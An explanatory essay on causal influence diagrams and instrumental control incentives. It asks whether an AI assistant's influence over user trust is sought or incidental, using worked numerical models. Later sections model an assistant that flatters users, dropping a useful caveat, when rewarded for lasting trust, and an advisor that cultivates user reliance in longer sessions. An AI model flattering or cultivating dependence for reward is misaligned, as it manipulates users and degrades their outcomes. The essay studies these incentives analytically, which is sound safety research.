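# How the choice of variables decides whether an AI's influence counts as sought

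## What does it mean to say that an AI sought the influence it gained?

An AI assistant that answers questions well will usually gain some influence over the people who use it. Suppose an assistant explains its answers honestly, so that a user can follow and check its reasoning. The explanations hold up, her work goes better, and after some weeks she accepts its advice on questions she would once have looked up herself. The assistant's answers now influence her decisions more than they did at the start. Did the assistant seek that trust, or was the trust a side effect of helping her?

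Influence is *sought* when it is a means or an end for the agent. It is *incidental* when it is a side effect that contributes nothing to the agent's utility, which measures how well things go by the agent's own objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of exercise, which makes people fitter and also dirties their gym clothes. Someone who exercises for fitness will reliably dirty their clothes but has no reason to want to, since dirtying them some other way wouldn't improve their fitness.

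The distinction bears on whether a helpful system is gaining power, because the amount of trust it has won does not by itself show what it has reason to do next. Two assistants may have won the same trust with the same honest explanations, even though trust is a means for one and incidental for the other. The first has a reason to keep cultivating trust when honesty stops producing it, for example by hiding a mistake or flattering the user. The second has no such reason, though it might still flatter for some other purpose.

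Incidental influence can do as much damage as sought influence. Everitt and his co-authors discuss a question-answering system whose only goal is to answer correctly. If people respect the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail because of the prediction. The damage to the company is the same whether or not the system had anything to gain from its failure, but the distinction affects the remedy and what one should expect of the system in other circumstances.

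An AI can seek influence without having desires in the human sense. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presents incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how it works inside, assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Calling influence "sought" in this sense means that gaining it helps the system achieve its objective in its environment.

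### Diagrams, models and policies

To make such claims precise, these researchers draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to lay out a decision and its consequences, and the causal version also requires the arrows to stand for causes. The diagram is a graph in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses. Utility nodes hold the numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Every other node is a chance node, which stands for a feature of the world that can take different values. An arrow between two chance nodes means that changing the first can change the second. An arrow into the decision node means that the agent observes something before it chooses.

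Carey and his co-authors use the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the students' test results, which are the lecturer's utility, both directly and through attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect illness.

A diagram of this kind shows only which variables can affect which others. A *structural causal influence model* also specifies the possible values of each node, a function that determines each node's value from the nodes with arrows into it, and random inputs, with their probabilities, that represent everything the diagram leaves out. The decision node is the only one without a specified function, because the agent supplies that function. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing based on what it has observed, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has higher expected utility.

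Once a policy is in place, we can use the model to answer "what if" questions. An *intervention* sets a node to some value, disconnects it from its usual causes, and carries the effects through the rest of the graph. All the chance in the model comes from the random inputs, so we can hold those fixed and compare what happened with what would have happened to the same students with the same illnesses, which we could not do with a table of probabilities.

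Suppose, leaving illness aside, that 80 students attend if the lecture is in person and 40 if it is online. The average test score is 50 points, plus 0.3 points for every student who attends, plus 10 points if the lecture is online, since students can then replay the difficult parts. Teaching in person gives 50 + 24 = 74 and teaching online gives 50 + 12 + 10 = 72, so the optimal policy is to teach in person.

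### The definition

Comparing 74 with 72 does not settle whether the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the choice of format affects the score both through attendance and through another channel. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest isolating the effect through attendance by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first copy influences the world only through the variable in question, and the second influences everything else. The agent has an incentive to control the variable if the choice made with the first copy matters to its utility.

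In the lecture example the procedure runs as follows.

1. Let the lecturer follow the optimal policy and teach in person. Attendance is 80 and the score is 74.
2. Ask what attendance would have been if she had chosen to teach online. The answer is 40. Keep that number and discard the rest of the imagined world.
3. Go back to the lecture in person, set attendance to 40, and work out the score again. It is 50 + 12 = 62, with no bonus for replays, because the lecture is still in person.

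The score falls from 74 to 62, so the lecturer's influence over attendance matters to her utility. The formats differ by only two points overall because the twelve-point effect through attendance is mostly offset by ten points in the opposite direction. Step 3 asks a "what if" question that takes the answer to step 2's "what if" question as its starting value, so logicians and statisticians call it a *nested counterfactual*. Statisticians who study how causes work through intermediate variables call the average difference between the two results the *natural indirect effect*.

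Now the symbols. Write X for the variable, d for a decision, and X_d for the value that X would have had under d. Write U for the agent's total utility, and U(X_d) for the utility that results when X alone takes the value X_d while the agent's actual decision stays as it was. Let c be the decision context, meaning whatever the agent observes before it chooses. Everitt and four co-authors gave the definition in *Agent Incentives* (2021): a model has an *instrumental control incentive* on X in context c if, for every optimal policy,

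E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c],

where E stands for the expected value under that policy.

The 2021 wording leaves implicit whether d means some decision or every decision. It must mean some decision, because the d that the agent actually chose would leave X unchanged and make the two sides equal. Carey and colleagues, who call the notion simply a control incentive, explicitly require that for each optimal policy there is a context with positive probability, and an alternative decision d, for which the two sides differ.

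The definition also requires its condition to hold under every optimal policy. Suppose an agent must get a message to a client and can either email or telephone, with equal success. The email's arrival matters if the agent's policy is to email, but would add nothing if its policy is to telephone. Since one optimal policy makes no use of the email, the model has no instrumental control incentive on its arrival, even if the agent in fact sends one. The definition therefore covers only what any optimal agent would need to use, and misses cases where an agent happens to use a means it could have done without.

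The sign ≠ registers a difference in either direction. If the bonus for online teaching rises from 10 points to 20, teaching online gives 82 against 74, so the lecturer puts the lecture online and attendance halves. If attendance were set back to 80 with the lecture still online, the score would be 50 + 24 + 20 = 94. The incentive on attendance is therefore present, yet nobody would say that the lecturer sought the empty seats. She accepts them for the sake of the replays. An incentive on a variable thus doesn't by itself show that the agent sought the change it produced in that variable. To call a *gain* in trust sought, one should also check that the gain, and not its absence, serves the agent's utility.

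With that proviso, the definition captures the idea of a means reasonably well. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats it as a formal account of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. The definition also covers ends, because a utility node that the decision can affect meets it in the same way as a variable on the path to that node.

### What the graph alone can establish

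Often nobody knows the functions in the model, so it helps to be able to read the incentives off the diagram. *Agent Incentives* proves that a causal influence diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A directed path follows the arrows at every step.

The criterion is sound, meaning that there can be no incentive without such a path. If no path leads from the decision to X, X would have had the same value whatever the agent chose, so step 3 of the procedure sets X to the value it already had and utility stays the same. If no path leads from X to utility, step 3 may change X, but the change doesn't affect utility. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal for every policy and every d.

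Conversely, if a diagram contains the path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. To construct one, let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later node on the path copy the node before it, including the utility node at the end, and fix any other utility nodes at zero. The optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the agent had chosen 0, X would have been 0, and setting X to 0 while keeping the decision at 1 lowers the utility to 0.

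The theorem guarantees only that at least one model with a given graph has the incentive, in which case the graph *admits* it. A particular model *has* the incentive only if the inequality holds for that model's functions. In the lecture example, if attendance contributed nothing to the test score, a cautious modeller could still keep the arrow from attendance to score, but the incentive would be absent. It would also be absent if attendance helped some students and crowded out others so that the average effect was zero. Everitt and colleagues list as a limitation of their 2019 analysis that a diagram can indicate incentives that are absent. They expect such cases to be rare in a mathematical sense, by analogy with a 1995 result by Christopher Meek about when connected variables are statistically dependent, but they do not prove it.

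The criterion is therefore more useful for ruling out an incentive than for establishing one. If the diagram includes every causal link that exists in the world, a missing path means there is no incentive, whatever functions relate the variables. If there is a path, the incentive may exist, but the criterion doesn't measure its strength.

The requirement that the path begin at the decision corrected the 2019 paper, which used *intervention incentives*. An agent has an intervention incentive on any variable that it would profit from manipulating, whether or not it can. Carey and his co-authors objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. In the lecture example, the lecturer would gladly cure her students' illnesses but cannot, so under the newer definition she has no incentive on them.

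### Side effects of optimal policies

The 2021 definition deliberately excludes side effects of the optimal policy. Every optimal policy may affect a variable in a particular way even though the model has no instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose we add a node for the number of cars in the university car park to the lecture example. It has an arrow from attendance and no arrows out. The car park fills up whenever the lecturer acts optimally, but the score is still 74 if the number of cars is set to what it would have been with an online lecture, so her influence on the car park is incidental.

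The question-answering system shows how this might be used. Ordinarily, an answer affects the state of the world because people read it, and the state of the world affects the reward because it determines whether the answer was right. This gives the diagram a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so it allows for an incentive to shape the world, for example by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. Everitt and his co-authors examine a fix that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, called the *counterfactual oracle*. After each query, a biased coin decides between two modes. In the first, people read the answer, and the reward is zero whatever happens. In the second, nobody reads the answer, and the system later receives a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was not.

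Neither diagram contains a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward, because the mode where people read the answer lacks the arrow from the world to the reward and the mode with a live reward lacks the one from the answer to the world. The later essay by Everitt and colleagues accordingly counts counterfactual oracles among the methods that remove instrumental control incentives. But in the reading mode the system's answers still move markets, and a mistaken prediction of bankruptcy could still ruin a firm. The redesign turns influence that the system might have sought into incidental influence without reducing it.

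The test looks simple to apply to the honest assistant. The user's trust is a means if it lies on a path from the assistant's answers to its utility and the functions along that path do not cancel out. If trust is a side effect that does not lead to utility, like the gym clothes, it is incidental.

### Who chooses the variables?

The test requires a diagram, and whoever draws it has to decide how to represent time. The definition covers a single decision, but trust grows over many conversations and may become useful only in later ones. The same essay describes two ways to handle this. The first holds every decision fixed except one, which is doubtful when later behaviour would adapt to the change being studied. The second treats a whole policy for many occasions as a single decision, which makes it unclear which of the original decisions an incentive belongs to.

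Another part of the work is deciding which arrows to draw. The 2019 paper states that "The CID must be known" (CID being the causal influence diagram) and expresses hope for more systematic modelling principles in future. It adds that people often know or can guess the rough structure of an interaction, and that where they are unsure, the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible structures. This advice is sensible when the doubt is about whether one thing affects another, because that is a matter of fact that an experiment might resolve.

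The definition ranges over policies, contexts and alternative decisions, but not over ways of dividing the world into variables. X must already be a node, and "X alone" has a meaning only relative to the other nodes. Two modellers might agree on every fact about the assistant and its user, yet one might combine the user's reliance on the present answer and her lasting trust in a single node while the other gives each its own. Both diagrams could be accurate. The definition leaves open whether they must lead to the same verdict on trust, and no experiment on the user would show which list of nodes to prefer.

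*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that researchers have used such causal diagrams to study systems that tamper with their own reward, to propose content recommenders that do not polarise their users, and to define what it means for an AI system to be honest, deceptive or manipulative. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to install incentives in personal assistants, calls the earlier analysis descriptive, meaning that it identifies what an agent has an incentive to do "given a causal graph". The doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy depends on description in a similar way, since it can permit a harm as a foreseen side effect but forbid the same harm as a means. In the causal framework, the modeller supplies the description, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive contains no rule for choosing it.

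## How does merging or splitting trust and task success change the verdict?

A single exchange is enough to show how the verdict can move. A user brings the assistant a task that she cannot complete on her own. The assistant can give her an answer together with its reasons (e, for explained) or the same answer without them (b, for bare). The case is fictitious, with round numbers that keep the arithmetic short. What happens next comes down to three yes-or-no variables:

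- R, reliance: whether she acts on the answer. The probability is 0.9 under e and 0.4 under b.
- S, task success: whether the task comes out right. The probability is 0.8 if she acts on the answer and 0 if she does not.
- L, lasting trust: whether she leaves the exchange ready to follow the assistant in future. The probability is 0.7 if she acted on the answer and 0.1 if she did not.

The assistant's utility U is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, so lasting trust itself adds nothing to U. Expected utility is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under e and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 under b. Giving reasons is therefore the only optimal policy. It also makes lasting trust more likely, with a probability of 0.64 compared with 0.34.

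The model also needs random inputs to answer "what if" questions about the same user. Of every 100 users, 40 would act on the answer with or without reasons, 50 would act on it only if it came with reasons, and 10 would ignore it either way. The answer would work for 80 of every 100 users who tried it. Of every 100 users, 10 would come away with lasting trust whether or not they acted on the answer, 60 only if they acted on it, and 30 in neither case. These three draws are independent. Other ways of sorting users into types could give the same probabilities without changing the averages below.

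*Discovering Agents* (2022), which proposes a procedure for finding agents in a causal model, advises modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. Success here therefore means that the task comes out right by any route. When this user ignores the answer, the task always fails, but that is because of her circumstances, not the definition of success. A colleague who stepped in to help could change it.

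### Drawing 1: three separate nodes

In drawing 1, each variable has its own node. The arrows form the path D → R → S → U, where D is the decision, and another arrow runs from R to L.

When the assistant gives its reasons, 90 of the 100 users act on the answer. The 50 who need reasons would have ignored the bare answer, b. To test reliance, we keep the explained answer but set R, for every user, to the value it would have had under b. Only 40 users then act, 32 tasks succeed, and expected utility falls from 0.72 to 0.32. The model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on R. Since more reliance means more utility, the assistant sought the gain in reliance.

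The same test on L gives a different result. With the bare answer, 34 users would have had lasting trust, compared with 64 now. Setting L to those values removes lasting trust from 30 users but doesn't change the outcome of any task. Expected utility stays at 0.72, so there is no incentive on L, and the gain in lasting trust is incidental.

The gain is still large. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for an agent's tendency to influence something whether or not the influence helps it. Someone worried about how much trust the assistant accumulates would want this broader notion.

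The example simplifies how people come to trust a system. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants rated songs that came with a recommendation, and every ten trials they rated their trust in the recommender. Their trust depended on the recommender's accuracy, formed within the first ten trials, and then persisted. This fits the idea that one good experience can have a lasting effect, but it also suggests that drawing 1 is missing an arrow from task success to lasting trust. Adding that arrow would change the probabilities of L but not the verdict, because L would still have no outgoing arrow.

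Drawing 1 is the finest of the drawings compared here, but finer ones are possible. A modeller could split reliance into being convinced by the answer and acting on it, and might then decide that lasting trust grows out of the conviction. The assistant would then have an incentive on conviction, which many people would call a form of trust.

### Drawing 2: reliance and lasting trust in one node

A second modeller accepts every number above but regards reliance and lasting trust as two aspects of one attitude, so she combines them into a single node T, labelled "trust". Such merging is routine in the framework. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats a set of random variables as identical to one variable whose value is the whole set. T records both R and L, so it has four possible values.

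| Value of T | Probability under e | Probability under b |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the answer, has lasting trust | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Acts on the answer, no lasting trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Ignores the answer, has lasting trust | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Ignores the answer, no lasting trust | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The diagram is now a single chain, D → T → S → U. If T is set to the value it would have had under b while the decision stays at e, the user acts on the answer with probability 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40, the task succeeds with probability 0.32, and expected utility drops by 0.40. The model has an instrumental control incentive on T, and the modeller reports that the assistant sought the user's trust.

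All of that drop comes from the reliance recorded in T. Changing only the lasting trust would leave expected utility at 0.72, because the function for S ignores that part of T. But the definition applies to whole nodes, so in this diagram it can't be applied to lasting trust separately. Similarly, if someone drew the exerciser's fitness and dirty gym clothes as one variable called "results of the workout", the laundry would count as part of what she wants.

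The two drawings are logically consistent. Drawing 1 gives a positive verdict on reliance and a negative one on lasting trust, while drawing 2 gives a positive verdict on the pair. All three verdicts can be true because an agent may want a pair of things for the sake of one and be indifferent to the other. The mistake is to infer from "the assistant sought T" that "the assistant sought everything that T records", which the definition does not support.

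The reply is less helpful in practice. A reader who has only drawing 2 cannot see that a negative verdict is missing, because the drawing has no node for it. The label "trust" adds to the problem because in ordinary speech it covers both acting on someone's advice today and being disposed to follow it next month. The reader will therefore naturally take a positive verdict on T as an answer to the question about next month.

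Drawing 2 also depends on task success not affecting lasting trust, which holds in this example but might not elsewhere. If success did affect lasting trust, as the recommender experiment suggests, T would be both a cause of success (through reliance) and an effect of it (through lasting trust). The diagram would then contain a loop, which the framework forbids.

### Drawing 3: task success and lasting trust in one node

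A product team might say it wants "a satisfied, loyal user". In Drawing 3, that outcome is a single node W, which records S and L together, while reliance stays separate. The chain is D → R → W → U, and U still depends only on whether the task succeeded.

Under e, the user ends up both satisfied and loyal with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Under b, the probability is 0.224. If W takes the value it would have had under b, the probability that the task succeeds and the user is loyal is 0.224, and the probability that the task succeeds and the user is not loyal is 0.096. Expected utility is again 0.224 + 0.096 = 0.32, and there is an incentive on W.

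In drawing 2, lasting trust counts as part of the means by which the assistant gets the task done. In drawing 3, it is on the other side of reliance and counts as part of the result. Someone who read the two reports without the numbers could conclude from drawing 2 that the assistant builds trust because trust makes people follow its answers, and from drawing 3 that it wants loyal users and gets them by being useful. Neither description is true of lasting trust in this example, because the assistant would give the same answer if every user forgot the exchange a minute later.

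Merging does not always have this effect. Suppose the modeller merges reliance with task success in a node called "successful help" and leaves lasting trust (L) as a separate node. The path then runs from the decision through successful help to utility, with an arrow branching off to L. Lasting trust still has no outgoing arrows, and the verdict on it is still negative. Its status changed in drawings 2 and 3 because it shared a node with something the assistant needs.

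### Drawing 4: reliance left out

A modeller can also change the verdict by leaving out a variable. Suppose he measures two things he can observe after the exchange, whether the task succeeded and whether the user says she would follow the assistant again. He draws no node for reliance and labels L "trust". The diagram then has one path, D → S → U, and a separate arrow from D to L.

Trust is incidental in this drawing because no path connects L to utility, so setting L to its value under b leaves expected utility at 0.72. The drawing would suit a developer very well if they wanted to report that the assistant does not seek trust. Lasting trust is incidental in drawing 1 too, but this drawing leaves out the variable that was sought there and uses the word "trust" for lasting trust instead.

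Drawing 4 also has a technical fault that the merged drawings do not share. Carey and colleagues require the random inputs of a structural causal influence model to be mutually independent. In drawing 4, S and L each have only one incoming arrow, which comes from the decision. If their random inputs were independent, success would not help predict lasting trust among users who received the same kind of answer.

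Task success is correlated with lasting trust. Of 100 users who receive reasons, 72 succeed at their tasks. All 72 acted on the answer, so 70 per cent of them have lasting trust. Of the 28 whose tasks fail, 18 acted on an answer that didn't work and ten ignored it, and about 49 per cent of the 28 have lasting trust. With bare answers the gap is wider, at 70 per cent against about 17 per cent. Reliance causes both success and lasting trust, so if the model omits reliance, the random inputs have to include its influence and are therefore correlated.

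*Heckerthoughts* (2023) connects the usual assumption of independent inputs with the modularity of causal interactions, roughly the idea that each variable has its own mechanism. A diagram with independent inputs also implies which variables should be unrelated once their direct causes are known. Drawing 4 wrongly implies that success and lasting trust are unrelated in this way.

The modeller might try to repair the drawing by adding an arrow between S and L to account for the correlation. He has a choice of direction, and either will reproduce the frequencies exactly, under both kinds of answer. If the arrow runs from success to lasting trust, L still has no path to utility and remains incidental. If it runs from lasting trust to success, L lies on a path to utility and the calculation changes. Under e, the task succeeds for 78.75 per cent of users with lasting trust and for 60 per cent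 of users without it. Setting L to its value under b then gives

0.34 × 0.7875 + 0.66 × 0.60 ≈ 0.66,

which is less than 0.72. The repaired model has an incentive on lasting trust.

Both arrows are wrong, because neither variable affects the other in the example. Yet the developer could not detect this from a table of outcomes, even after assigning explained and bare answers at random. Everitt and colleagues argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model of the world, and drawing 4 illustrates why. To rule out an arrow from lasting trust to success, one would have to change lasting trust by some other route and check that success did not change. For instance, the developer could show some users a favourable independent review after they had finished the task. One could also observe reliance and put it back in the drawing.

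If the modeller leaves out both reliance and lasting trust, the fault disappears. The diagram D → S → U, with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.32, correctly models how the answer affects the task but includes nothing about trust.

### Changing the facts instead of the drawing

All four drawings start from the same user, probabilities and utility. We now change the situation so that the user may return with further questions after the exchange, and the developer rewards the assistant if she follows its advice then. We represent this as an additional reward of 0.5 whenever L is 1, so U = S + 0.5L. In drawing 1, this adds an arrow from lasting trust to utility.

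Expected utility under e becomes 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.04. Under b it is 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.49, so giving reasons is still optimal. Setting L alone to its value under b gives

0.72 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.89.

The loss of 0.15 is the part of the assistant's utility that depends on its influence over lasting trust. The model now has an instrumental control incentive on L, and since more lasting trust means more utility, the assistant seeks the gain. This result holds without merging the variables, and splitting them would not change it.

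This change has no visible effect in the original two-way choice, because the assistant gives reasons either way. But suppose there is a third option, in which the assistant adds flattery to its reasons. The user acts on the answer as often as before, but the compliments replace a useful caveat, so the probability that acting on the answer succeeds falls from 0.80 to 0.78. The probability of lasting trust among those who act rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Overall, flattery lowers the probability of success from 0.72 to 0.702 and raises that of lasting trust from 0.64 to 0.82.

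With the original utility, flattery is worth 0.702 and plain reasons are worth 0.72, so the assistant doesn't flatter. With the later reward, flattery is worth 0.702 + 0.41 = 1.112 and plain reasons are worth 1.04, so it does. Changing the reward therefore changes the optimal policy, which redrawing the diagram cannot do, because a merged node that keeps all the probabilities also keeps the expected utility of every option. The second modeller, who reports that the assistant sought "trust" under the original utility, must also predict that it will pass up flattery, even though flattery would gain more lasting trust for a loss of only 0.018 in expected utility.

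Her drawing also fails to separate an assistant that would flatter its users from one that wouldn't, which the question about trust was meant to do. With the later reward in place, setting T to its value under b lowers expected utility from 1.04 to 0.49, so the verdict in drawing 2 is that the assistant seeks trust. The verdict was the same without the reward. In drawing 1, the verdict on lasting trust depends on whether the reward is present.

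Even in drawing 1, though, a positive verdict doesn't mean the assistant will flatter. If the later reward has weight w, removing the assistant's influence over L lowers its reward by 0.30w, so any weight above zero creates an incentive. Flattery adds 0.18w in later reward but loses 0.018 in task success, so it raises total reward only if w exceeds 0.1. At a weight of 0.05, lasting trust is still a means to reward, but dropping a caveat to gain it would lower the assistant's total reward.

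*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies a similar trade over many rounds. In its model, a user follows an advisor's messages some fraction of the time, and that fraction can grow. Each round, the advisor either answers as helpfully as it can or sends a slightly less useful message that cultivates reliance. Its reward is the user's approval, which depends on the message's quality and rises with reliance, because a user who already defers to the advisor second-guesses it less.

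In Oberman's numerical example, a cultivating message immediately lowers approval by 0.1. Starting from no reliance, it also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round until the session ends and the advisor's influence resets. The advisor discounts each round by a factor of 0.95. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message sent in the first round raises approval in the 14 rounds that follow, and the discounted gains total about 0.097, slightly less than the initial loss. A 16th round brings the total to about 0.102. The optimal advisor therefore never cultivates reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

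People set the session length when they deploy the advisor, and changing it changes what the advisor does. Changing the reward would too. If reliance added nothing to approval, a cultivating message would reduce the reward by 0.1 and bring no later benefit, however long the session lasted. Lasting trust likewise brings no benefit under the original utility. Oberman calls the rule for how reliance grows a deliberate caricature, so the switch between 15 and 16 rounds is not an estimate for any real assistant. But the model gives reliance a separate value in each round, so following the advice now and being ready to follow it later remain separate variables, and readers can see exactly which later benefit makes cultivation worthwhile.

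### Trust inside the utility or inside the decision

A modeller can go further than combining two chance nodes and merge trust into the utility node. Suppose the assistant's objective is the user's rating, with one point for task success and half a point for lasting trust. A modeller may draw the rating as a single utility node and omit S and L, leaving D → R → U. The rating is an end for the assistant, so trust becomes part of that end.

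Expected utility is 1.04 under e and 0.49 under b, the same as with the later reward. Task success accounts for 0.40 of the 0.55 difference and lasting trust for 0.15, but the single node does not show this split. Whether real training signals combine approval with success in this way is an empirical question. If they do, drawing the rating as one node is accurate, and the positive verdict on trust is justified.

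In the original example, the assistant maximises S alone. A modeller who added lasting trust to the utility would misdescribe the assistant by giving it a different objective, under which it would start to flatter. Drawing 3 avoids this because U still depends only on the success recorded in W. A modeller can place lasting trust in the node just before utility without altering the assistant's choices, as long as the utility doesn't depend on that trust.

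At the other extreme, trust can be merged into the decision by describing the assistant's options as "winning the user over" and "leaving her unconvinced". The diagram is then just D → S → U, with no node for trust. Winning the user over is now something the assistant does, so we can't ask whether it sought this as an effect.

If the new labels are just other names for e and b, the numbers stay the same and only the wording is misleading, since "winning the user over" fails with one user in ten. If the modeller takes the label literally, so that choosing it guarantees reliance, expected utility becomes 0.80, although the real assistant can achieve only 0.72. An effect can be included in the decision without distortion only if the agent controls it completely. The assistant doesn't have that control over reliance, because the user decides what to do with the words it sends.

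The table lists the verdicts. Its third column shows expected utility when the assistant still gives its reasons but the node named in that column takes the value it would have had under the bare answer.

| Drawing | Expected utility under e | After setting a node to its value under b | Verdict on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: R, S and L separate | 0.72 | R: 0.32; L: 0.72 | Reliance sought, lasting trust incidental |
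| 2: R and L merged as "trust" | 0.72 | Merged node: 0.32 | "Trust" sought |
| 3: S and L merged as "a satisfied, loyal user" | 0.72 | Merged node: 0.32 | Lasting trust part of something sought |
| 4: R omitted, L labelled "trust" | 0.72 | L: 0.72 | "Trust" incidental, but the random inputs are not independent |
| 1 with a later reward of 0.5L (facts changed) | 1.04 | R: 0.49; L: 0.89 | Reliance and lasting trust both sought |
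| Trust inside the utility, as a rating (facts changed) | 1.04 | Rating: 0.49 | Trust part of the end |
| Trust inside the decision, as a new name for e | 0.72 | No node for trust | None |

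## Which redrawings are legitimate, and what do they preserve?

Drawings 1, 2 and 3 have the same probabilities and the same best choice for the assistant, but they differ on whether its influence on trust counts as sought. Whether a modeller may swap one for another depends on what a redrawing has to preserve, which might be the paths in the graph, the effects of interventions, the value of each option to the agent, or whether influence on a particular variable counts as sought. A redrawing can preserve some of these without preserving the rest.

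When a modeller merges several chance nodes, the new node keeps every arrow between the group and the nodes outside it, and the arrows inside the group disappear. Tara Anand and colleagues call a graph built in this way a cluster diagram, and they require it to contain no cycles. The results on merging below are short deductions from this rule and the definition of an instrumental control incentive. They were made for this report, not taken from a published theorem, and they assume that no decision or utility node is merged.

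### What merging does to paths

If one member of a merged node lies on a directed path from the decision to utility, the merged node does too. Replacing each member on the old path with the merged node removes only the arrows between members, so the remaining arrows still lead from the decision through the merged node to utility. By the path criterion in *Agent Incentives*, the new graph then admits an incentive on the merged node. Merging therefore can't hide a possible incentive from someone who reads only the graph, but leaving out a variable can, as leaving out reliance did in drawing 4.

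The converse fails, because merging variables can create a path that none of them was on. Suppose the decision affects lasting trust, L, which affects nothing else. The assistant has no influence over the user's skill, K, which affects whether the task succeeds. A modeller then merges L and K into one node, "the user's state". The decision has an arrow to this node because of L, and the node has an arrow to task success because of K, so a path now runs from the decision through the user's state and task success to utility.

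Suppose that 60 of every 100 users are skilled, and that with an explained answer 90 per cent of the skilled users and 60 per cent of the others succeed. Expected utility is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If the user's state takes the value it would have had under the bare answer, some users lose their lasting trust, but all of them keep their level of skill, so expected utility is still 0.78. The merged graph admits an incentive that the model does not have. This false alarm arises because the merged graph also fits models in which lasting trust helps the task, and it cannot record the modeller's knowledge that trust doesn't help here.

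A more general result covers this case as well as drawings 2 and 3. If Y lies on no path from the decision to utility, then the model has an incentive on the pair (X, Y) exactly when it has one on X. Either Y doesn't lead to utility, so setting it doesn't change utility, or the decision doesn't reach Y, so the test sets Y to the value it already had. In drawing 2, lasting trust didn't lead to utility, so the verdict on "trust" was the same as the verdict on reliance.

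### When merging changes the incentive itself

The result is less clear-cut when both members lie on paths to utility, because their effects can cancel. Suppose an assistant decides whether to admit that it is unsure of an answer. Admitting it (D = 1) raises both the user's trust in the assistant's honesty, X, and her doubts about its competence, Y, from 0 to 1. Utility is X − Y, plus 0.1 if the assistant admits it is unsure, because the user then catches a few more errors. Admitting it gives 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.1 and staying silent gives 0, so admitting it is the only optimal policy.

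Setting X to its value under silence lowers utility to −0.9, and setting Y to its value under silence raises it to 1.1, so the model has an incentive on each. If a modeller merges X and Y into "the user's opinion of the assistant" and sets the pair to its value under silence, utility stays at 0 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. The merged node has no incentive, although a path still runs through it. Someone relying on this model would conclude that the assistant has no stake in the user's opinion of it, when it gains trust in its honesty as a means and accepts the doubts even though they lower its utility.

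The bonus of 0.1 avoids a technicality. Without it, utility is X − Y, and both options are optimal because each is worth 0. There is still an incentive on X and on Y but none on the pair, provided that the alternative decision d in the definition can differ between optimal policies, as Carey and colleagues' wording allows.

Merging variables can also produce an incentive that neither had alone. Suppose an explained answer convinces the user by its reasoning (X = 1) and also leads her to a reliable source it cites (Y = 1), and either is enough for the task to succeed. If only one of these variables takes the value it would have under the bare answer, the other is still enough and utility stays at 1. If both do, utility falls to 0. So the model has an incentive on the pair but not on X or Y separately.

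*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives an example of this pattern in which lightning and a dropped match both occur, and either alone would have started a forest fire. If a cause is an event without which the fire would not have happened, neither counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock's definition counts both, because it also covers what would have happened if the other event had been absent. The definition of an instrumental control incentive has no such clause. A modeller who always splits variables as finely as possible will therefore miss some means that an agent needs, just as one who merges them will miss others.

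Splitting avoids this risk when the modeller only inserts a new node along an existing arrow, such as a node for being convinced between the answer and reliance. The verdicts on the old nodes then stay the same, because the old variables still respond to one another exactly as before. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest something similar for judgements about what caused what. They expect problems when new variables open a path that the coarser model lacked, and they leave open a full mathematical account of when verdicts remain stable.

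### Merges that create a loop

The framework rules out merges that create a cycle. Merging two variables creates one exactly when a directed path runs from one to the other through a variable outside the merge, because the path then leaves the merged node and returns to it. Drawing 2 would create such a cycle if task success also raised lasting trust.

Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who plans to go camping on the first weekend in June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and start a forest fire. Suppose a modeller represents the forest with one variable, whose values are no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June. Whether he goes camping then depends on the forest variable, and the forest variable depends on whether he goes. The equations have a solution, but they imply that starting a fire in June would cause him to go camping.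 Using separate variables for the forest in May and in June removes both the loop and the false prediction.

The same repair works for trust, because the user relies on the answer before she learns whether the task succeeds and forms her lasting trust afterwards. A modeller who still wants to merge the variables can also avoid the loop by adding success to the merged node, so that no other variable lies between its members. That merge is permissible, but it puts everything of interest into one variable.

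### One value with several effects

So far, a merged node has recorded the values of all its members. In practice, people often reduce those values to a single score, which creates a different problem. The standard example is total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) recounts that researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite.

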